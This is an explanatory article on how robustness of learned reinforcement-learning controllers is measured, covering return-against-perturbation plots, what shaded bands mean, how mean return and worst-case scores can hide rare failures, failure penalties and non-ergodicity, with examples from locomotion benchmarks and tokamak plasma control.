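# Mean return, tail risk and constraint violations in robustness tests of learned controllers

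## What does a plot of return against perturbation show?

A robustness test of a learned controller measures how well the controller works when physical conditions differ from those in training. Reinforcement learning produces such controllers by trial and error. A program acts on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a score for each action, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. Simulators get friction, mass and delay somewhat wrong, and real equipment wears, so engineers want to know how much a controller's performance depends on the simulator's exact settings. They usually test this by changing one physical quantity in steps and plotting the controller's average score at each value.

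Balancing a pole on a moving cart is about the simplest task that illustrates all the terms. At every time step, the controller receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and sends a command to the cart's motor. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps those measurements to the command. The simulator returns a *reward* after each step, which in a common version is one point if the pole is still up. An *episode* is one run, from a nearly upright start to a fall or a time limit of, say, 1,000 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, so a policy that never drops the pole scores 1,000. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying each successive one by a further factor slightly below one. Some record a cost instead of a reward, in which case lower numbers are better.

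Training also involves chance, because the neural network starts from random weights and the program tries random actions. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random draws, and different seeds give different policies even when nothing else changes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the training algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and the trained policy to an individual animal. Most of the confusion about robustness plots comes from mixing up the algorithm and the policy.

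Failure does no damage to a simulated pole, but a legged robot's fall or a tokamak disruption can damage real equipment. A legged robot falls when it can no longer bring its weight back over its feet and its body hits the ground. In simulation, a programmer has to define a fall numerically. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, count a two-link pole as fallen once its tip is at a height of 1.0 metre or less. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in place. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its confinement and dumps heat and electromagnetic force on the walls. One tokamak run, called a discharge or a shot, corresponds to an episode.

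### Building the plot

The researcher first picks a parameter to perturb and a range of values to test. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups perturbations by whether they change the policy's observations, its actions or the environment itself, which includes mass, friction and wind. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scales the gravity, body shape and motor strength of simulated walking machines up and down by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Lee and Lee apply a constant sideways force of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 6 units to their two-link pole.

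The range of perturbations tested can affect how good a method looks. At a force of 4, the training method that Lee and Lee propose has about half the average cost of its best rival (2.63 against 5.13). At a force of 6, the costs are 7.29 and 8.01. A plot that stopped at 4 would have shown a large lead, with no sign that it would shrink at higher forces.

Next the researcher freezes the policy, so that it learns nothing more, and runs n episodes at each value of the parameter. Common choices of n are small: 20 for Chen and colleagues, 50 or 100 for Lee and Lee. The episodes differ because the starting position varies a little, and sometimes because of noise. The height of the curve at parameter value θ is the average return there:

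M(θ) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Joining the points gives the curve. Its lowest point is the worst-case mean, which despite the name is still an average over episodes.

M(θ) describes one policy at one parameter value, but most published curves also average over seeds. The researcher trains five or ten policies with the same method, computes M(θ) for each, and plots the mean. To get a single number per method, researchers also average over parameter values, which gives every tested value the same weight regardless of how likely it is to occur on real equipment. Chen and colleagues rescale each task's returns to a common scale, then average over the perturbation settings within each factor, over the factors within each task, and finally over tasks.

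### What a shaded band can mean

The shaded band usually drawn around the curve can show different kinds of variation. Readers tend to take it as the range in which the controller's behaviour will fall, which is only sometimes correct. In an invented example, a researcher trains five pole-balancing policies and tests each for 20 episodes at half, normal and double pole mass. At double mass, the five policies average 900, 880, 860, 840 and 420 points, so the plotted mean is 780. The band could show the variation between these five averages. It could also show the variation between one policy's episodes. The policy that averaged 900 points, for instance, completed 16 episodes and dropped the pole halfway through the other four. Or the band could show the variation between the three masses, at which the averages over all five policies are 990, 1,000 and 780.

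| Band | Half-width in points | Effect of much more data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over the 20 episodes of the 900-point policy | 205 | Settles at that policy's true spread |
| Standard deviation over the five policies | 202 | Settles at the method's true spread |
| Standard deviation over the three mass values | 124 | Depends on which masses the researcher tests |
| Standard error of the mean over the five policies | 91 | Shrinks towards zero |
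| 95% confidence interval for that mean | 251 | Shrinks towards zero |

The bands of 205 and 202 points would look the same on a plot, but one describes a controller that drops the pole in a fifth of its runs, and the other describes a training method that produced one bad controller out of five. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variability across repeated runs of one fixed policy separately from variability across training runs.

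A band over seeds is also poor at revealing erratic episodes, because each policy enters it as an average of 20 episodes. Averaging 20 independent returns divides their standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, so the 205 points of scatter in the example shrink to about 46.

The standard error is the standard deviation over policies divided by the square root of their number. It measures how precisely the mean is known, not how far a single policy or episode may fall from it. Patterson and colleagues stress that, with enough seeds, a confidence interval narrows around the mean however much individual policies vary. To show the range, they recommend tolerance intervals, which are built to contain a stated share of policies and do not shrink to zero width with more data.

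The interval is also unreliable when there are few seeds. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the common formula, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which would be 177 points in the example. For five policies the correct multiplier is 2.78, which gives the 251 points in the table. But that interval extends to 1,031 points when the maximum score is 1,000, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the scores of 900, 880, 860, 840 and 420 don't follow one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that skewed scores are common in this field and that bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed scores, often do better.

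An interval around the mean cannot correct for bad runs that are missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues trained a well-known algorithm on a small navigation task where about 5% of training runs ended in very low scores. A sample of ten runs includes none of these about 60% of the time, and the reported mean is then too high and its interval too narrow. By the same arithmetic, a sample of five runs includes none of them 77% of the time.

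Published plots use most of the kinds of band on this list. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) shades a 95% bootstrap confidence interval from five seeds with 20 episodes each. In *GEM* (2026), which includes a sweep over body mass, the shading shows variability across tasks, not across seeds or episodes.

### The 2017 template

Much of the current practice goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). They trained two programs together. One learns the task, and the other, the adversary, learns to push the simulated body to make the first one fail. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces, so a policy that withstands the adversary should also withstand a wrong friction coefficient.

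Pinto and colleagues trained policies at the standard settings and tested them at others. They varied the mass of a pendulum, or of the torso in three simulated running and hopping robots, and plotted average reward against mass for robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and for an ordinary training method. They did the same for friction on the three robots. For two of these, they also varied mass and friction together and showed the results as heatmaps. They left out a swimming robot because neither quantity affected it much. The RARL curves fall more slowly than those for the ordinary method, in some cases much more slowly. The mass plots show standard deviations, but Pinto and colleagues do not state whether these were calculated across policies or episodes.

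Pinto and colleagues also drew percentile curves, which show variation between training runs but are easy to misread as variation between episodes. For each task they trained 50 policies from different seeds, sorted them by final reward, and plotted the reward at each percentile. The tenth percentile is therefore roughly the fifth-worst of the 50 policies, not the worst tenth of one policy's episodes. The curves suited their purpose because they wanted a method that trains reliably, and on the walking task only a small fraction of ordinary training runs gave a stable gait. A buyer who can train 50 policies and keep the best has little use for the lower end of such a curve and needs to know the spread of episodes within the policy he keeps.

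One table in the 2017 paper lists the mean and standard deviation of return for the single best policy of each method. With only one policy, the deviation is presumably across episodes. On the two-legged walker, the RARL policy scores 5,854 ± 159 and the ordinary one 5,418 ± 87. On the cheetah-like runner, the scores are 5,444 ± 97 and 5,093 ± 44. The RARL policies have higher mean returns, but their returns vary about twice as much, so the better average did not come with a steadier controller. The deviations are still small relative to the means, and these tests used standard settings, so the difference is not alarming.

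Pinto and colleagues plot mean return, although they trained their controllers with the worst outcomes in mind. In the same paper, they argue that maximising expected reward over all conditions is risk-neutral and assumes a known distribution of conditions. They name conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, as their real target.

### The same measure in 2026

Later papers have kept using this template. Herremans and colleagues reused the torso-mass and friction sweeps so that nobody could suspect them of picking parameters that make their method look good. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACER, a descendant of RARL that weakens the adversary's incentive to attack when the simulated robot is already close to falling. The paper takes its test environments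 and most settings from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023), whose method, QARL, RACER builds on.

Every five training iterations, Wu and colleagues remove the adversary, run the policy over a grid of parameter values such as mass and friction, and average the return over the whole grid. They call this equal-weight average the robustness metric; Pinto and colleagues had called the same kind of average risk-neutral. The training curves show the mean of this metric over five seeds, with a band of one standard deviation across seeds. After training, heatmaps show the episode return at each combination of parameter values. Each cell has only one colour, so a heatmap cannot also show a band.

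A narrow band in these curves means that five training runs had similar grid averages. Wu and colleagues mostly read it as stability across seeds. A reader cannot tell from either figure how much one policy's return varies from episode to episode at, say, low friction.

The numbers also need care when used to compare methods. In a separate test, against an adversary trained to defeat the finished policy, RACER scores 299.9 ± 46.7 on a walking task and QARL scores 253.5 ± 46.6. The difference of 46 points is about 1.6 times its standard error, and with five seeds per method it would need to be about 2.3 times to be significant at the 5% level. On a hopping task RACER scores 190.1 ± 190.7. The spread is as large as the mean, so the five policies are very unlikely to perform alike. Wu and colleagues credit RACER with reduced variance in this test, but an older method in the same table has a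 much narrower spread on all three locomotion tasks, though with a lower mean. On the cart-pole task RACER, QARL and RARL all score about 498 out of a possible 500, so the task is too easy to rank them.

### Two different questions

Researchers plot return against perturbation to see which training method loses less return as conditions get worse. Averaging over episodes and seeds is reasonable here because they are studying the method, and each policy is a sample from it. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones and found the robust group ahead by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance and by 5.1 at the harshest. The robust methods scored higher throughout, but they lost about five points more between the mildest and harshest levels.

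An operator about to install a policy needs to know how often that policy will fail, and many episodes from its single training seed are the evidence he needs. Policies trained from other seeds don't matter to him, but they do matter for a claim about the training method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is right about such claims when it says, "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote." *PiHand* (2026), for instance, varies friction, object mass and noise for a simulated robot hand but uses one seed per method, which is weak evidence that one method beats another.

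The reader also needs a different vertical axis, such as the share of successful attempts, which the *PiHand* sweep and *APEX* (2026) both use. In *APEX*, a robot arm inserts a peg as joint friction rises from 0 to 30. When the arm simply replays recorded motions, its success rate drops by about two thirds over that range, from 20% to 7%. Its tracking error grows by only about a quarter, from 20.6 to 26.4 thousandths of a radian, so the error curve alone would make the decline look moderate.

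Lee and Lee plot average cost for their two-link pole and report the fall rate next to it. At a sideways force of 4, policies from their method fall in 8% of episodes, and those from the rival methods fall in 54 to 100%. The fall rate is much closer than average cost to what an operator wants to know, but the 8% is pooled over 20 seeds with 50 episodes each. The resulting total of about 80 falls in 1,000 episodes could mean that every policy falls four times in 50, or that one policy falls every time and the other 19 share 30 falls.

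## How can a high average hide a rare, serious failure?

A controller that sometimes fails can have a higher average return than one that never does. In an invented example, two controllers run episodes of 1,000 steps at three levels of perturbation, say with friction slightly, moderately and badly wrong. Controller A scores 1,000 when it survives and 0 when it fails. It fails in 0.1% of episodes at the low level, 1% at the middle level and 2% at the high level. Controller B, which is more cautious, never fails and scores 970 in every episode at every level.

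A's mean returns are 999, 990 and 980, all above B's constant 970. A is the better controller if a failure only means restarting a simulation. But an operator may well prefer B on a large tokamak, where a failure means a disruption, because at the high level A averages only 10 points more per shot than B, about 1%, and disrupts the plasma once in 50 shots.

The reason for A's high curve is simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability of failure, S the average return of episodes that survive and F the average return of episodes that fail. The mean return is then

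M = (1 − p) × S + p × F = S − p × (S − F)

Failures lower the mean by their frequency times the points lost per failure. For A at the high level, this is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 points. A controller that scored 980 in every episode would have the same mean and no failures.

Mean cost can hide rare failures in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also found this pattern in trained policies for a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals past hazards. Policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method, had a mean cost of 19, but the costliest 10% of episodes averaged 139 and the rest averaged less than 6. Their returns were too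 low for anyone to choose them for performance, but they would have passed a safety check based only on mean cost.

### Why failures often cost so few points

Rare failures barely change the mean return because they occur in so few episodes. If returns range from 0 to 1,000, a failure rate of 0.1% can lower the mean by at most one point.

The other factor, S − F, depends on how the designer wrote the reward function. Many reward functions have no penalty for failure, and a failed episode stops earning reward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a widely used simulated one-legged robot, works this way. The robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, plus points for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians. A robot that falls loses only the reward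 it would have earned in the remaining steps.

A late fall therefore reduces the return very little. Suppose a hopper earns 3,800 points at an even rate over a full 1,000-step episode. If it falls at step 900, it still scores 3,420. Falling then in 2% of episodes would lower its mean by only 7.6 points, or 0.2%. If Controller A earned one point per step and each of its failures came at step 900, its means would rise to 999.9, 999 and 998.

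On a tokamak, a late failure can do more harm than an early one. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to start up plasmas on the Chinese tokamak EAST. During a 1.2-second episode, the plasma current rises from about 41 kiloamperes to a target between 200 and 350. A disruption near the end would release more energy than one near the start but lose less reward.

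Adishchev and colleagues reward the policy every millisecond for being close to its targets. They list no separate penalty for ending an episode early, so the policy appears to lose only the reward it could have earned in the remaining time. An episode ends early if the simulated plasma loses its equilibrium, but also if the current is more than 50 kiloamperes off target, a much milder fault. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), on an American tokamak, training episodes end when the plasma's shape is more than 16 centimetres off, simply to make training easier. The number of early endings in such simulations is therefore not the number of disruptions, and the lost reward does not measure damage.

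Adishchev and colleagues report results as percentages of 1,024 simulated runs rather than as mean return. The controller lifted the plasma off the wall into the intended type of configuration in 86% of runs and was still holding it there at the end of 58%.

### Putting a price on failure

One remedy is to subtract a penalty, C, from the return whenever the controller fails. A's return on failure is then −C instead of 0, and its mean becomes 1,000 − p × (1,000 + C). B has the higher mean when C exceeds 30/p − 1,000.

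| Perturbation | A's failure rate | A's mean without penalty | Penalty above which B wins | The same penalty in runs of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 999 | 29,000 | 29.9 |
| Middle | 1% | 990 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| High | 2% | 980 | 500 | 0.5 |

The penalty per failure needed to rank B above A is largest where A fails least often. At the low level, it is 29 times the maximum score, so a penalty that looks severe may not change the ranking.

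The last column helps to judge whether a penalty is reasonable. If the only harm is downtime, each missed run loses the 970 points that B would have earned in it. If a failure stops the machine for the length of ten runs, the penalty is 9,700 points, and A's means become about 989, 893 and 786. A is still better at the low level, but B is better at the other two, so the curves cross. With 100 missed runs, B is better at all three levels. The choice of controller therefore depends on how long the repair takes, which the plot doesn't show. Choosing C means deciding how much reward the damage is equivalent to, even if the designer thinks of it as tuning.

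*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this calculation in reverse. For rewards in published work on self-driving cars, it finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, assuming that each trip either succeeds or crashes halfway. Driving has the higher expected return at any lower crash rate, so choosing a reward implicitly means accepting crashes up to that rate. Similarly, A and B have the same mean return when A fails in 30/(1,000 + C) of its episodes. With no penalty this is 3%, so A ranks above B on the plot at any lower failure rate.

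The published rewards did badly on this test. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Even by the strictest reward's standard, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers and still be acceptable. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing game, but the others were meant for driving. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit of reward. They point out that even deaths have an official price, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Repair bills and lost experimental time on a tokamak should be easier to price.

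Designers of tokamak controllers use penalties. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policies could earn at most 100 points per second of control and received a large negative reward for triggering any condition that ends an episode. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), a paper on safe plasma shutdown, uses small penalties for breaking limits that the controller should preferably respect and large ones for breaking limits that it must respect.

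A penalty that works well in training does not necessarily reflect how serious the damage is. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best-scoring policy also the one least likely to reach an unsafe state. In their simplest example, the agent loses one point per step, and entering the unsafe state ends the episode. If the penalty for entering it is also one point, the best policy goes straight there, because this ends the losses soonest. Once the penalty exceeds two points, the best policy goes to the goal instead. In general, the necessary penalty grows with how long an episode can last and how much chance affects the outcome. The policy stays unsafe if the penalty is too small, but raising it too far slows learning.

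*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly proves that, with a large enough penalty, an optimal policy always takes safe actions where they exist. Both results put safety ahead of any amount of task reward. This is reasonable for training, but it would favour B even if a failure wasted only five minutes. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the true reward, which measures outcomes, separate from any adjustments that help the program learn.

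Because future penalties are discounted, a penalty that looks enormous in an undiscounted return may have almost no effect on training. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at 10,000 steps per second. A penalty 500 steps ahead, or a twentieth of a second, then counts for less than 1% of its nominal size when the program evaluates an action.

### Failures that never enter the data

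Even a perfectly chosen penalty has no effect on the plot if the test contains no failures. With 30 episodes per level, the chance of seeing no failure of controller A is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 97% at the low level, 74% at the middle level and 55% at the high level. The chance of seeing none at any level is 39%. The plot is then a flat line at 1,000 with a zero-width band, which makes A look perfect.

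If one of the 30 episodes fails, the average falls to 967, just below B's 970. At the high level, A therefore looks 30 points better than B in 55% of such tests and worse than B in the other 45%. No test of this size can produce the true difference of 10 points. A penalty makes the estimate even less stable. If the penalty C is 29,000, one failure lowers the average of 30 episodes from 1,000 to 0.

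Real failure rates can be far lower than A's. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 30 or even 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have shown no falls. In their driving example, one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so a car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles has a negative expected return, and the company should not deploy it. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 100 million miles of ordinary test driving.

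### What one machine experiences over time

The calculations so far treat every episode as a fresh start. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) raises a separate objection to relying on the mean, even when it is known exactly. The average over many parallel runs can differ from a single machine's average over a long time. A process is *ergodic* if the two averages agree, and the objection applies to processes that are not ergodic.

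The main example is a coin-tossing game in which a player starts with 100 points, gains 50% on heads and loses 40% on tails. The average over all players grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply a player's points by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses 10% every two tosses. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four are losses. In the long run, the average keeps growing because of an ever-smaller share of extremely lucky players, while almost everyone else ends up with close to nothing.

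Baumann and colleagues then let a standard learning program choose what fraction of its points to stake. They ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, and the median result was 0.00025 points. When they trained the program on the logarithm of its points instead, the median was 5,645. The first policy still had the higher mean, at about 48,000 points over a million runs, compared with about 16,000 over 100 runs for the second. The program had worked as designed, but the first policy would still ruin nearly every player who used it.

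The argument applies to this game because gains and losses compound, but it can also apply when a failure is permanent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd or a longer, safe one. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one earns 80, but on each short trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A robot that always takes the short route will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing more.

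Controllers A and B can be compared in the same way. Suppose A's first failure destroys the machine. A's expected total return then falls behind B's at the 61st episode at the low level, the sixth at the middle level and the third at the high level. These totals are still averages over many imagined machines, but they cover a machine's whole life instead of one episode. If failure is permanent, the main mistake is to average over too short a period. The coin game is a harder case because its expected total stays misleading however long the game lasts.

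The argument does not apply if the machine always returns to normal. Baumann and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that the two averages agree in the long run if the system settles into the same pattern of behaviour wherever it starts, which roughly means that it can get out of every bad state. If engineers fully repair A's machine after each failure, 10,000 runs at the middle level will include about 100 failures, and the average return per run will be close to 990, as on the plot. The engineers still need to decide how much weight to give those failures.

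A tokamak can usually run again after a disruption, so the non-ergodicity argument is weak for a single mild disruption. It is stronger if damage accumulates from shot to shot, or if one severe event could end operation for good. There is little evidence yet that correcting for non-ergodicity improves ordinary controllers. In the 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues trained cart-pole policies on one pole length and tested them on a pole twice as long. Their method did only slightly better than the standard one over five runs, though it did much better on a simulated reaching arm.

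### When the mean is the right measure

The mean has the advantage of using every episode, whereas the worst return comes from only one. It is also unbiased, as Knox and colleagues note, so estimates from repeated tests are neither too high nor too low on average. If returns vary little, a few dozen episodes can be enough to estimate it precisely. When every return lies between 950 and 1,000, for example, 30 episodes give the mean with a standard error of less than 5 points. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about tightly bounded returns, and they object to relying on the sample mean only in cases where a rare catastrophe can outweigh everything else.

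The mean is also the right basis for a decision if failures are reversible and the reward fully accounts for them. Over thousands of runs, an operator's total reward, including the repairs he pays for, will be close to the number of runs times the mean, so he has little reason to pay extra for a steadier controller. If A controls a small laboratory robot that someone can pick up and restart in a few seconds, choosing B would give up 20 points per run at the middle level for almost no benefit.

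Some researchers hold that the mean is always enough if the reward penalises failures heavily enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the *reward hypothesis* from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, according to which any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some reward. On this view, someone worried about disruptions should penalise them more heavily and keep using the average. That is coherent and, for repairable failures, probably correct. But most robustness plots show the mean of the benchmark's own reward, whose penalties may be too small. In *Hopper*, a fall loses only the reward left in the episode. That penalty is about right in a simulator, where the robot is back on its foot at the next reset, but far too small for a machine that breaks when it hits the floor.

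## What does “worst case” mean in a robustness benchmark?

Many benchmarks report a worst-case score next to the average. This score is usually the lowest of several averages, so it can hide failures too. In the earlier example, controller A has a worst-case score of 980 and the cautious controller B has 970, so A again ranks higher even though only A ever fails.

### Four quantities with one name

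Researchers use "worst case" for at least four quantities. The most common is the *worst-case mean*, the lowest point of the curve M(θ) over the K parameter values tested:

W = min { M(θ₁), M(θ₂), …, M(θ_K) }

The *worst episode* is the lowest return of any single run. If Rₖᵢ is the return of episode i at parameter value k, it is

E = min over all k and i of Rₖᵢ

The worst episode's score is 0 for A as soon as the test contains one failure, and 970 for B. It is the only one of the four quantities that involves no averaging over episodes. Its weakness is that it tends to drop as the test gets longer and doesn't show how often a controller fails. Given enough episodes, a controller that fails every second time and one that fails once in a million both score 0.

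The third quantity is the return against a *trained adversary*, a second program that learns to disturb the controller. Let J(π, π′) be the mean return of policy π when it faces adversary π′. The quantity is then

V = min over all adversaries π′ of J(π, π′)

Nobody can try every adversary, so researchers train one and report the mean return against it. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On a pole-balancing task, two of the methods they compared had learned to keep the pole up despite an adversary during training, but both failed against the new one. The trained adversary may be weaker than the strongest possible one, so the measured return tends to be above the true minimum.

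The last quantity comes from theory. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It includes a table or function P that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, P is unknown but belongs to an *uncertainty set* 𝒫. The value of a policy is its expected return under the worst member of the set:

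V = min over all P in 𝒫 of J(π; P)

Chen and colleagues describe the classical goal as finding the policy with the highest such minimum. The minimum is over dynamics, but J is still an average over episodes, so A still ranks above B if the set contains only the three levels of the example. For one special type of set, the minimum equals the conditional value at risk.

Theorists also distinguish between a static version, where one P holds throughout the episode, and a dynamic version, where P may change at every step. An unknown body mass is static. An example of the dynamic version is a floor that could become slippery each time the robot pushes off and sticky each time it needs to slide. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, explain that a fixed policy has the same value in both versions if the uncertainty at each state and action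 is independent of the uncertainty everywhere else. Mass does not meet this condition because the same mass affects every state, so the dynamic version can be more pessimistic than the real problem.

### The lowest of many 30-episode means

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of the worst-case mean. Its method, M2TD3, keeps a short list of candidates for the worst parameter value during training. Each update improves the policy for the candidate with the lowest predicted return.

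Tanabe and colleagues tested the method on 19 simulated tasks, varying one, two or three parameters such as friction and body mass. They took ten equally spaced values of each parameter, giving 10, 100 or 1,000 combinations. At each combination, they ran 30 episodes and averaged the returns. The worst-case score is the lowest of these averages. They did this for ten training runs per method and reported the mean of the ten scores. With three parameters, testing one policy takes 30,000 episodes, but the returns are averaged in groups of 30 before the lowest value is chosen.

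The worst-case mean is useful for finding conditions in which a policy performs badly. Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with *domain randomisation*, which draws new parameter values at random before each training episode. In one task, the policy balances a pole whose mass can be anything from 1 to 31 units, with a normal value of 4.9. Averaged over all the masses tested, M2TD3 scores 966 and domain randomisation scores 932, both close to the maximum of 1,000. M2TD3 has a worst-case mean of 822, but domain randomisation's is 318 because its policies do badly with very light poles.

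### Results from the 2024 benchmark

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built a standard benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, around the same idea. It places a uniform grid over the parameter ranges and runs several episodes at each grid point. Their main comparison varied three parameters at once on five tasks with simulated bodies. For each method, they trained ten policies from different seeds and ran each policy for five episodes per grid point.

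Returns on the five tasks have very different sizes, so Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each method's score v before averaging:

normalised score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3 is an ordinary training algorithm, run here only at the normal parameter values. Scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, so a score of 0.5 means that a method improved on TD3 half as much as M2TD3 did. The table averages the scores, and their standard deviations across seeds, over the five tasks. NR-MDP trains a policy against an adversary that tampers with the policy's commands.

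| Method | Worst-case mean | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.0 ± 0.60 | 0.0 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 and domain randomisation each score best on the measure they try to maximise, which is the worst-case mean for M2TD3 and the average for domain randomisation. RARL has a better worst-case mean than TD3 but a lower average. On the cheetah-like runner, for example, RARL's worst-case mean is −212 against −546 for TD3, but its average over the grid is 207 against 2,351. Zouitine and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

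The standard deviations are large partly because of the normalisation. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3 beats TD3 by about 7,300 points, which count as one unit. The ten M2TD3 policies have a standard deviation of 24,300 points on this task, or 3.3 units. A small unit also gives a task too much influence on the overall average. The humanoid task accounts for about 40% of the gap between 1.0 and 0.52, although the difference there is only about half its standard error. In the raw scores, M2TD3 is clearly ahead of domain randomisation only on the four-legged Ant, where its worst-case mean is 2,323 against 20. Its lead on the two-legged walker is about 1.8 standard errors, and the differences on the other three tasks are smaller than one standard error.

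Even raw scores can be hard to compare between papers. On Ant with three varied parameters, Tanabe and colleagues reported a worst-case mean of about 100 for M2TD3, while Zouitine and colleagues got 2,323 with the official M2TD3 code. On the hopper, the two papers agree closely, with 284 and 274. A different simulator version might explain the discrepancy on Ant.

Scores against adversaries are even less comparable. Zouitine and colleagues also tested RARL and NR-MDP policies, each against the adversary it had trained with. On the cheetah, NR-MDP scored 10,990 and RARL scored −74, but NR-MDP had the lower worst-case mean on the parameter grid. The two adversaries have different powers, and Zouitine and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the methods.

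### Errors in the minimum

The lowest of several measured averages is usually too low as an estimate of the lowest true mean. Each average contains some random error, and the lowest one is likely to come from a parameter value where that error was negative. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) has a short proof for the highest of several averages, and the same argument applies to the lowest. Let θ* be the parameter value with the lowest true mean. The measured average at θ* is correct on average, and the lowest measured average cannot be higher than it. On average, then, the lowest measured average is at or below the true minimum. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) adds that no estimator is unbiased in every case, even if each separate average is unbiased.

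The bias can be large. Suppose a controller's returns have a true mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 200 at every grid point. Its true worst-case mean is 900, but if the errors are normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

| Grid points | 5 episodes at each | 30 episodes at each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 762 | 844 |
| 100 | 676 | 808 |
| 1,000 | 610 | 782 |

A finer grid makes the same controller look worse. The bias also grows with the spread of the returns, so it is zero for a controller like B, whose returns never vary. The measured worst-case mean therefore slightly penalises erratic controllers, but this penalty is unintended and depends on the size of the test.

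A simple check is to use the existing episodes only to choose the worst parameter value, then run new episodes there. The new average is an unbiased estimate of the mean at that value, so on average it is at or above the true minimum. The true worst-case mean probably lies between the old and new results, or close to them.

Rare failures cause the opposite error. With 30 episodes per level, controller A has no failures in 39% of tests, and its worst-case mean in those tests is 1,000. In the rest, it scores below B. With five episodes per level, A has no failures in 86% of tests and scores 800 or less in the rest.

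A grid can also miss the worst condition. Ten evenly spaced values of Ant's torso mass between 0.1 and 3.0 are about 0.32 apart, so a narrow band of masses at which the legs start to oscillate could lie between two of them. Halving the spacing roughly doubles the number of episodes when one parameter varies and multiplies it by about eight when three vary.

### Searching for the worst setting

A program can search for bad conditions instead of relying on a fixed grid. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson do this in their training method, IWOCS (short for incremental worst-case search). It first trains a policy by domain randomisation, searches for the parameter values where that policy does worst, and trains a new policy at those values. It then combines the policies and repeats the process, starting with a new search.

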